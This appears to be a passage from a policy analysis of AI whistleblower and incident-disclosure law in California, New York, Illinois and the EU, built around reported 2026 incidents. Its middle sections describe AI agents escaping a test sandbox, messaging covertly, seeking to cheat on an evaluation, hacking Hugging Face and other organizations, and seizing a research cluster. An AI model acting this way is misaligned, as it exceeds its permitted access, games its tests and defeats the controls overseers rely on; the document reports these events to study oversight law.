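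Developers can still voluntarily publish system cards for smaller models, as the major companies did before SB 53. But an employee who found a falsehood in such a card might need a law other than SB 53, perhaps the one on unfair competition, to show that the falsehood was illegal. A company could also extend its SB 53 framework to all its models. Failing to follow it might then be a violation even for the smaller ones, which gives a cautious company a reason not to extend it.

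Outsiders have little chance of checking whether a model was trained with enough computing for SB 53 to cover it. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models have typically been too high, so observers may have assumed that the law covered models that it did not. An employee with access to the training records could calculate the amount. She can report missing disclosures as violations only if the company has wrongly treated the model as exempt.

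The Bing test would have fallen into this gap. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the threshold, so SB 53 would not have required any disclosure about it. Kokotajlo told a newspaper that the test had gone ahead without an internal review, which was neither a violation of SB 53 nor an obvious danger of catastrophe. California's current protections would probably not have covered his disclosure.

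The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments on the act's definitions, but they had to be submitted before June 1, 2026, six months before Kaplan's post. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. A lower threshold would cover more models but also more companies. The investor David Sacks raised this objection in October to a draft federal bill that would set the threshold at 10^25. He said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The objection is weaker against SB 53 because its heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

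### Other facts that no duty covers

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI systems, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These are important facts about AI development that aren't about a particular model or incident, and Anthropic says the public needs more information of this kind. SB 53 doesn't expressly require any of these measurements. A competitor that kept its own figures private would break no disclosure rule, and the public might learn them only from an insider.

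In other cases, neither a frontier developer nor its staff may know of the danger. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, describe University of Toronto research showing that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Anyone can download such models, so the person who discovers a misuse may be a security researcher or a victim. Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting for open models and AI agents. Protecting employees of the largest AI companies would help little with these systems.

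An employee who knows of a danger that the law doesn't cover might want to tell the lawmakers who could amend it. SB 53 doesn't list state legislators among the people covered employees may report to. It does list any "federal authority", but LawAI cautions that this may not include members of Congress. However, the Attorney General may choose to pass a covered employee's report to the Legislature.

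### How much better enforcement would change

The share of hidden hazards that companies conceal lawfully is unknown, but an invented example shows why it matters. Suppose companies hide 100 hazards a year, 40 by breaking disclosure rules and 60 lawfully, and insiders reveal one in five of each, or 20 in total. If better enforcement halves the violations, companies hide 80 hazards and insiders expose 16. That is only a fifth fewer, because enforcement doesn't affect the 60 hidden lawfully. If companies also weakened their promises and could lawfully hide 10 more hazards, insiders would expose 18 of the 90 hidden.

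The backstop argument holds for the 40 hazards that companies must disclose, but not for the 60 they may lawfully hide. In practice, insiders probably reveal fewer than one in five of those 60, because the law protects fewer of the people who report them.

| Defect | Example | Could an outsider find it? | Could an insider find it? | Would California law protect an employee who told the authorities? |
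|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | A system card reports a test that never took place | Seldom | Yes, from the test logs | Yes, any employee |
| Omission the law forbids | The company never notifies OES of a critical safety incident | Yes if the missing item should be public; otherwise only if the incident leaves traces outside | Yes, if she knows of the incident and that nobody reported it | Yes, any employee |
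| True statement that misleads | A summary gives the 99 percent refusal rate and omits the 70 percent | Sometimes, by testing a released model | Yes, if she has seen both results | Yes, if she reasonably believes it is materially misleading |
| Lawful redaction or confidential filing | A company blacks out how testers defeated its safeguards | Can see a redaction but not what it hides | Yes, if she has access to the full text | Only a covered employee reporting catastrophic danger |
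| Framework that promises little | A company only has to "consider" a bad test result | Can see the weak promise but not the danger behind it | Yes, if she knows the detailed results | Only a covered employee reporting catastrophic danger |
| Fact that no duty covers | A dangerous model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train | Sometimes, by testing a released model | Yes, if the company has noticed the danger | Only a covered employee of a frontier developer reporting catastrophic danger |

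## The loss-of-control incidents of 2026: who revealed what

As far as outsiders can tell, neither companies' required reports nor whistleblowers revealed any of the 2026 incidents. The public learned of them from victims, outside researchers, reporters, officials and the companies' voluntary statements. If disclosure rules make whistleblowers less necessary, the required reports should have revealed much of what went wrong in AI testing that year, and if the public needs insiders to expose what companies hide, insiders should have revealed some of the incidents.

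### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full abilities, it used fewer safeguards than its public products have. The test environment should have kept the models off the internet, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on them got online, exchanged messages without authorization and looked for ways to cheat on the test. Some inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers. Over the weekend of July 11, they broke into its servers and took a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the attack. The California Attorney General describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days.

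Some people at OpenAI had seen early signs. In late May an internal team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On July 4 heavy agent activity knocked out an internal system. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, then fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was.

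About six weeks before the attack, an employee who understood the May findings could therefore have told those leaders something they needed to know. An internal warning might have been enough, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone gave one. The Attorney General's allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs fits either case.

### Who spoke first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, was the first public account. The company had detected and stopped an intrusion by AI agents earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know which model powered the agents. OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the source on July 21. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* confirms that Hugging Face's disclosure came first.

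Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. The Attorney General writes that OpenAI claims it found out only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But in its July post, OpenAI credits its own security team with discovering the activity. In August, OpenAI added that an alert had flagged unusual activity in its network on July 19. It said investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI then notified Hugging Face. OpenAI's published account seems more likely, since Hugging Face did not know who the attacker was on July 16.

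The two versions may be more compatible than they look. Hugging Face's announcement had been public for three days when the alert went off, and OpenAI's investigators may well have recognized the attack from the description. If so, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's post and then told Hugging Face who the attacker was.

The details took longer to come out. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding more information. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions, saying the company was still investigating. On August 26, OpenAI published the report, 36 days after first admitting its role. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published an independent study the same day. OpenAI seems to have set this timetable itself, since no disclosure law is known to have applied.

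### How the other incidents came to light

OpenAI had disclosed one escape before it admitted to the attack. On July 20, it said a pre-release model had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 28, OpenAI added that its agents had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It said it had found nothing else of the same severity or scale.

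Anthropic then revealed that its models had hacked three organizations during testing, and Meta revealed that one of its models had hacked another company. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, links all these tests to one security startup, Irregular. Irregular's staff may have been among the first people able to notice the problem, but SB 53's special protection for safety staff does not cover contractors.

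Outsiders exposed the hijacking of a German-language wiki by OpenAI's agents, which Reuters reported on September 4. Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah write in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI had kept the incident quiet for weeks until external investigators found it, and that the company refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents. The three help AI whistleblowers and oppose self-regulation, so they are not neutral. In mid-September OpenAI announced six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behavior, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026).

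On June 18, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent got into a public-facing portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public about 14 weeks after it happened, following a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it.

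Two days after the first reports from Australia, news broke that OpenAI's agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. OpenAI said the agents had read public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and that it had found no evidence of a breach. On the day OpenAI disclosed this, the AI research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The next day, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its most advanced models.

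| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model posts to GitHub | Before July 20 | July 20 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Weekend of July 11 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | The victim, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents enter accounts on four other services | During the Hugging Face incident | July 28 | OpenAI |
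| Anthropic models hack three organizations | Before the disclosure; exact date unclear | Within days or weeks of July 21 | Anthropic |
| Meta model hacks one company | Before the disclosure; exact date unclear | About a week after Anthropic's disclosure | Meta |
| Google model hacks three companies | May | August or September | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German-language wiki | Weeks or more before it became public | September 4 | Outside investigators and the press |
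| Six more cases at OpenAI | Various | Mid-September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | September 23 | Australia's prime minister, after a call with OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents use SEC and Census Bureau websites | Before the disclosure; exact date unclear | About September 25 | OpenAI |
| Apparent OpenAI agents try to hack an Education Department website | Before the disclosure; exact date unclear | Same day as the SEC and Census cases | Transluce |
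| More than 80 losses of control during OpenAI's tests | Various | November 16 | The Attorney General, after OpenAI told his office |

Some of these entries probably overlap, since the 80 losses of control may include several of the others.

Companies revealed half of these entries without any known inquiry about the specific case. But all of those disclosures came after Hugging Face's announcement, which had given every developer a reason to search its own records. They somewhat resemble the unraveling that Grossman and Milgrom described, in which silence becomes suspicious once others have disclosed. The unraveling was incomplete, since Google confirmed its incidents only when a newspaper asked, and OpenAI kept the wiki incident private until outsiders found it.

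Victims and outside researchers were a useful check when agents left traces on other people's computers. Hugging Face had the staff and software to detect an attack and reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. Other victims may be less capable. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Australian officials noticed the intrusion before OpenAI told them.

These outsiders can also reduce how much a whistleblower adds. In the worked example, whistleblowing added *w*(1 − *r*), the chance that an insider speaks times the chance that the company does not. If an outsider independently notices the hazard with chance *v*, whistleblowing adds only *w*(1 − *r*)(1 − *v*). With *r* at 0.6, *w* at 0.2 and an invented *v* of 0.5, that is 0.04 instead of 0.08. But if an incident stays on the company's own computers, *v* is close to zero and whistleblowing still adds nearly 0.08.

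In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. There was no outside victim to report the incident, and the public knows about it because OpenAI chose to publish it.

### Why the attack triggered no duty to report

Pho reported that, according to the state, the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the existing disclosure and enforcement rules. Applying the act's four categories of critical safety incident to the attack shows why.

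Three of the categories clearly don't fit. Tampering with weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The third requires an actual catastrophe, and neither company has described damage anywhere near $1 billion, though Hugging Face had the expense of rebuilding compromised computers and replacing credentials.

Only the fourth category, a model's deception of its developer, is open to much dispute. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they used deception, because exploiting a flaw in a computer system doesn't necessarily involve deceiving anyone.

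The category also excludes behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion applies because it had asked the models to hack. A critic could answer that the company had asked them to hack an assigned target and had not designed the evaluation to test whether they would subvert OpenAI's own controls. The critic seems to have the better argument.

Even so, someone would have to show that the attack demonstrated a materially higher risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. OpenAI gave critics some support by calling the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. But the agents were pursuing answers to a test, and their conduct could be alarming without making a catastrophe on that scale materially more likely. The state's reading is therefore defensible, though it could have read this category more broadly.

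SB 53's other duties did not fill the gap. The research model that led the attack was for internal use only, so OpenAI had no duty to publish a transparency report about it, and any assessment of the model's catastrophic risk would have gone to OES in a confidential summary.

Suppose the act had required a company to report any escape by a frontier model from a test environment within 15 days of discovery. If the 15 days had started with the alert on July 19, the report would have been due on August 3, nearly two weeks after OpenAI's public admission, and would have added little to what the public knew. But if they had started on May 26, when an agent first reached the internet according to OpenAI's timeline, the report would have been due on June 10, a month before the attack.

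The second calculation assumes that OpenAI "discovered" the escape when one internal team saw it. A company could argue that it discovers an incident only when someone with authority understands what happened. Incident reporting therefore depends on employees reporting problems to senior staff, and a wider definition of an incident would make those internal reports more important.

If an employee saw the escape in May and wanted to report it outside the company, SB 53 gave her little help unless she was on the safety staff and reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic.

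### What OpenAI asked California to change

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Constantin, it was the first major AI company to seek changes to the act. The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

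In an August 2025 letter to the governor, OpenAI (2025) had taken a different position, urging California to align its rules with emerging global standards and avoid duplicating what other democratic governments already required. The two positions are compatible in principle, but the 2026 request would add state duties, although OpenAI had earlier warned against duplication.

OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, covering conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify. The hacks at Anthropic, Google and Meta probably would too, if the models reached confidential data. Even the failed attempt on the Education Department's website might qualify, because the definition includes conduct that "could" bypass controls.

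Several other incidents might not. The Australian portal held aggregate statistics, so a company could say its agent had compromised nothing confidential. The SEC and Census pages were public. Hijacking a wiki does not necessarily expose confidential information. The takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster had no third-party victim and, as far as is known, neither did the internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed in May.

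The definition would therefore cover the attack that embarrassed OpenAI but might leave out the warning signs that came before it. The proposed monitoring duty could still help, because a company that watches its models during training is more likely to notice an escape early. However, the company could notice an escape without telling anyone outside.

The changes Constantin describes concern models and monitoring. They would help employees indirectly, by giving them more violations to report, but they would not restore protection for contractors or protect warnings to outside evaluators.

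### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Bonta makes his allegations on "information and belief", so he still has to prove them.

Bonta cites two older state laws. Under the unfair competition statute, he alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it deliberately removed safeguards from them and failed to follow its own policies. He also argues under the public nuisance law that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that those people should not have to pay to protect themselves. He seeks an injunction, civil penalties and an order to abate the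 nuisance.

Neither law is SB 53, which Bonta does not mention in his opening allegations. The unfair competition statute covers unlawful practices as well as deceptive ones, so the state could in principle use it to argue that OpenAI broke SB 53, for instance by departing from its own framework. But much of the case, as he introduces it, would be possible without SB 53. It does depend on what OpenAI had published, because OpenAI could not have misled anyone with assurances it never made.

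The most important new fact is that, according to Bonta, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Earlier public accounts had described only a fraction of these incidents. Bonta's opening allegations do not break the figure down, and it is hard to interpret without a definition of lost control, since it might include both an attack on another company and an agent that opened a forbidden web page.

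He also alleges that OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with already public or heavily redacted material. If he is right, the investigation produced a count that nobody outside the company had, but few of the details needed to judge it. The subpoenas did not uncover the first incident, because the investigation began only after Hugging Face and OpenAI had made the attack public.

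Some of Bonta's descriptions are more alarming than other accounts. For example, he writes of attacks on foreign government databases that store sensitive health information. He may mean the Australian portal, but the Australian government described its contents as aggregate data.

OpenAI had given its account before Bonta sued. It says that it lowered the safeguards to learn what its models could do, and that it ran the tests in what it believed was a highly isolated environment. After the attack, it locked away the research model, delayed its frontier training runs and tightened its controls. It said of the Australian incident that "our models took actions we did not intend", and Altman conceded that the company had not disclosed incidents as fast as it would have liked. OpenAI presented the attack as new and unforeseen, while Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's statements from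 before the lawsuit do not address his charge that it withheld information from investigators.

### The White House accord and three dismissals

In late September Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for OpenAI. Koch and his co-authors write that one of its four commitments is to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". An employee who reported that a company had broken one would therefore face the same problem as before SB 53, because a broken promise is not necessarily a violation of law.

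Two days after the signing, by the same account, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been a point of contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to study the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust but gave no further details, and it denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

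The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring, and said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He said he was told OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an error by OpenAI's IT staff had left accessible to her. She said she reported it within minutes.

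The three gave their account in a letter that they sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and made public. They wrote that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had chilled its culture of open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. A company may legitimately dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and staff aren't entitled to share everything with an evaluator. But OpenAI's brief explanation leaves other employees unsure what they may share, and those whose job includes answering an evaluator's questions may answer fewer of them. That would weaken a channel that had just helped produce METR's study of the attack, one of the few independent accounts available.

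California's whistleblower laws probably give little protection to this kind of disclosure. They protect reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. A letter sent after the dismissals also cannot have been the reason for them. If any of the three had earlier reported a suspected violation or a catastrophic danger to a manager, that report could have been protected, but the published accounts mention no such report.

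### The resignations

David Robinson says he led the writing of the public safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major product launches, so he could have known whether they were accurate. He resigned after three and a half years, and on October 3 he published an essay in *The Atlantic* arguing that the company's culture was "broken".

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay via TechCrunch. Robinson wrote that OpenAI works by trial and error, fixing its guardrails after it finds problems, and that this guarantees periodic failures, which grow in scale as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to be as careful as the nuclear and aviation industries. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, according to KLVI's *OpenAI Safety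 Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

In the reported passages, Robinson criticizes how OpenAI works but does not say that a particular safety report was false or that OpenAI left out a result. If he knew of such a defect, he could have reported it to the Attorney General with legal protection. SB 53 does not explicitly protect disclosures made in a magazine essay like his.

The departures from other companies were similar. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in early September and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). He said he had seen firsthand how fast the systems were improving while nobody yet knew how to control them safely. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before, and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind.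 Both had raised concerns about increasingly capable systems and were moving to independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says he believes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly because of luck. He warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He does not report a specific violation or reveal a previously unknown incident. He calls for stricter reporting of incidents and near misses, minimum standards for safety frameworks, and independent assessments to check that companies meet them.

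Such warnings can make disclosure rules more likely to pass or improve, even when the insiders reveal no particular fact. Benton was also going to METR, where he could examine companies from outside using what he had learned inside one.

None of these seven people is known to have made a protected disclosure. The three dismissed researchers were in a dispute about sharing information with outsiders, and the others issued public warnings. Employees may still have used the protected channels by reporting problems internally or giving the Attorney General information in confidence. An unnamed insider may also have prompted the *Wall Street Journal* to ask Google about its hacks. In his complaint, Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of a catastrophic loss of control, but he could have taken their words from a public statement. The state's first annual summary of reports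 by covered employees, due in 2027, may show whether any of them went to his office during these months.

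## How other laws and bills combine the two

New laws on frontier AI tend to copy SB 53's disclosure duties, but they differ widely in what they let employees report. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on having developers publish safety frameworks, citing the three state laws and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

In California, if a company's system card reports a bioweapons test that the company never ran, any employee, such as an engineer who has the logs, can safely report this to the authorities. But if the company ran the test and got an alarming result that no law requires it to disclose, only certain safety staff can safely report the result, and only if they reasonably fear a catastrophe.

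### The "substantial and specific danger" standard

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but that the dangers they were worried about were still legal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

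Some laws protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not the employer has broken a law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act has long used this test, but the Act covers only government employees. Sayidali and colleagues write that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up.

One such case involved Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, who lost her job after telling the *Washington Post* in 2003 that accidents had increased on a parkway where she had too few officers on patrol. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the law protected her, based on how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be.

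SB 53 uses nearly the same words but requires the danger to reach its threshold for a catastrophic risk. A safety researcher who believed that a model would help someone poison ten people could meet the ordinary test but not SB 53's.

The ordinary test still excludes many complaints. A complaint that AI companies are moving too fast would probably fail because it identifies no particular danger. An employee who saw OpenAI's agents reach the internet from a closed test environment in May 2026 would have had a better claim, because she could have named the system and the flaw. But she would still have had to show that it was reasonable to expect serious harm to the public, even though the agents had not yet attacked anyone.

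### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, repeats most of SB 53's duties, including the ban on misleading statements.

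New York's law is stricter than California's in a few places. Companies must describe their practices "in detail", and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the filings. According to Cooley, the office may also consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. California gave its agency no similar power.

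Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days from "discovery". The reasonable-belief standard makes it harder than California's wording does for a company to delay reporting until its executives understand what happened, but it doesn't settle whether an engineer's knowledge counts as the company's.

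However, New York's law uses California's definition of an incident. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a wider definition. It included a model acting without a user's request and the critical failure of a technical control, even if nobody was hurt, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The June version also barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Under that rule, an employee who thought a model was too dangerous to release could have reported its release as a violation of law. The amendments removed the rule, so the employee could no longer report the release on that basis.

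#### The whistleblower section that New York dropped

The first draft of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), introduced in March of that year, protected employees who told the developer or the attorney general about an "unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm". The protection applied "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law" and extended to contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. A court could impose a penalty for retaliation of up to $10,000 per employee, payable to the person who suffered it.

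The version of the bill that passed in June 2025, also published by the New York State Senate, contains neither this section nor a requirement for annual audits, although Cooley describes the 2026 amendments as removing both. The bill's sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores, explained at the time that his office believed the state's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, also suggest that existing protections are probably why the final act has none of its own.

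#### What section 740 covers

Bores was referring to Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which applies to every industry. The section, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who tell a supervisor or a public body about their employer's activities, policies or practices. They must reasonably believe that the conduct violates a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Public bodies include state legislators and members of Congress.

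The protection applies whether or not the report was part of the employee's job. This matters to safety testers, whose job includes reporting problems. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, warns that without such a clause an employer may argue that a tester was "merely doing their job" and deserves no protection.

In New York, an engineer could report either the false card or the alarming result without belonging to a special safety staff or predicting more than 50 casualties. Although New York has no whistleblower provision written for AI, it protects most employees better than California does when they report something the company had no duty to disclose.

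Before going to the authorities, the employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, if she reasonably believes that the company would hide the evidence, or if her supervisor already knows and will not act. The rule may lead an honest company to correct its system card, but it also warns a dishonest manager. If a court finds her lawsuit baseless, it may order her to pay the company's legal fees, a risk that Ganz and Koch think lawmakers should remove.

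Bores's explanation is fairly convincing for the developers' own employees but weaker for outside testers. The dropped section would have covered someone at a testing firm who reports on the firm's client, but Section 740 may not protect her because it concerns the conduct of a person's own employer.

Section 740 may also protect few of the people who build frontier models. State employment laws mainly cover people who work in the state, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California.

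### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires independent audits. No other US jurisdiction does, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The center says the three state laws appear to be coordinated, with each state adding a part.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. From that date, developers must publish transparency reports, notify the state of critical safety incidents within 72 hours and avoid misleading statements. They do not have to publish and follow a safety framework or hire an auditor until January 1, 2028. An employee who discovers during 2027 that her company skipped a test promised in its framework may therefore have no violation to report under the act, unless the company also misled people about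 it.

#### The yearly audit

Each year, a large developer must hire an outside firm to check whether it has followed the act's rules on frameworks and reports. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The firm gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer can restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

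An auditor who compared the false system card with the test logs could discover the missing test without an employee's help. To that extent, audits substitute for whistleblowing. But they take place once a year, and the auditor may not know which records to request. METR also stresses that the audit covers procedure and doesn't assess whether the models are safe. If a company had an alarming result that the act did not require it to disclose, an auditor could see the result and still find the company in compliance.

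Auditors would work faster if employees could speak freely to them. The act doesn't list auditors among the people safety staff may report to. However, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act protects some reports to a supervisor at an organization under contract with the employer, which might include an auditing firm. This could matter to someone in Tomek Korbak's position, whom OpenAI dismissed after a dispute over his communications with an outside evaluator.

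#### Three overlapping protections

The special section for safety staff closely follows SB 53, down to the anonymous internal channel.

The general Whistleblower Act is broader. Any employee may tell a government agency or a supervisor about a practice that she believes in good faith to be illegal or to pose a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". She doesn't have to tell her employer first. Sayidali and colleagues write that states mostly protect only reports of violations and name New York as the exception, but Illinois is another. Because of this older law, the special section's high threshold for danger doesn't matter for most purposes, though only the special section provides the anonymous channel.

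SB 315 also adds a sentence to the general act that forbids retaliation against an employee for disclosing in good faith "any violation" of the AI law. The act's main clauses name the people or bodies that may receive a protected report, but the new sentence doesn't, so it may protect an engineer who gives the false system card and the logs to a newspaper. It would not protect her if she gave the newspaper the alarming result and the company had broken no rule. Ganz and Koch advise American lawmakers against protecting disclosures to the public, because such protection would be unprecedented in the United States. Illinois may have done so anyway, but only for violations. A disclosure duty there gives employees something to report and may also widen the choice of people they can tell.

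Illinois also avoids a problem that LawAI identified in California, where companies and safety staff report to different offices. The Illinois attorney general receives both incident notifications and employees' reports, so his office can check one against the other.

The act appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, but it cites section 30, which has nothing to do with whistleblowers, instead of section 20, which contains the protections. A court may well read the exemption as lawmakers presumably meant it, but an employee deciding whether to trust the state with her name would want to know beforehand whether her report is exempt.

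### The European Union

Unlike the state laws, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to reduce certain risks as well as disclose them. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models normally apply to those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold, although the EU's AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. The Act may therefore cover many of the models that fall outside SB 53 because developers trained them efficiently.

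Companies can comply by following a Code of Practice, whose chapter on safety and security OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta declined, so it must show in some other way that it complies. METR summarizes what the signatories must do. Before putting a model on the European market, they send the AI Office a report that explains why its risks are acceptable. After a serious incident, they must report within the following periods:

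- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

These companies follow up at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and their reports must analyze its root cause. An employee who knew that the company had misidentified the cause could correct the report. SB 53's short form does not require companies to state the cause.

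The public sees less under the Code than in California. A signatory shares its framework with the AI Office and must publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Code encourages companies to explain the framework to their staff but doesn't require it, and an engineer who has never read the framework can't easily tell that her company has broken it. For companies covered by SB 53, California's publication rule partly solves this problem, especially when a company uses one document for both laws, as OpenAI does with its governance framework.

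#### Reporting to the AI Office

The Code commits signatories to a healthy "risk culture". One way to achieve this is by not retaliating against employees who tell the authorities about systemic risks. Signatories must also inform workers each year about their whistleblower policy.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 offers stronger protection, and the AI Act extends it to reports of breaches of the act. The Directive forbids retaliation and covers contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Authorities must generally acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Ganz and Koch recommend both deadlines to American legislators.

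These rules came into force in stages:

- August 2, 2025: the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.
- November 2025: the AI Office opened an online tool for whistleblowers.
- August 2, 2026: the AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties, and the Directive's protection for reports about the AI Act began.

For about eight months, then, people could use the tool without the protection that the Directive now gives them.

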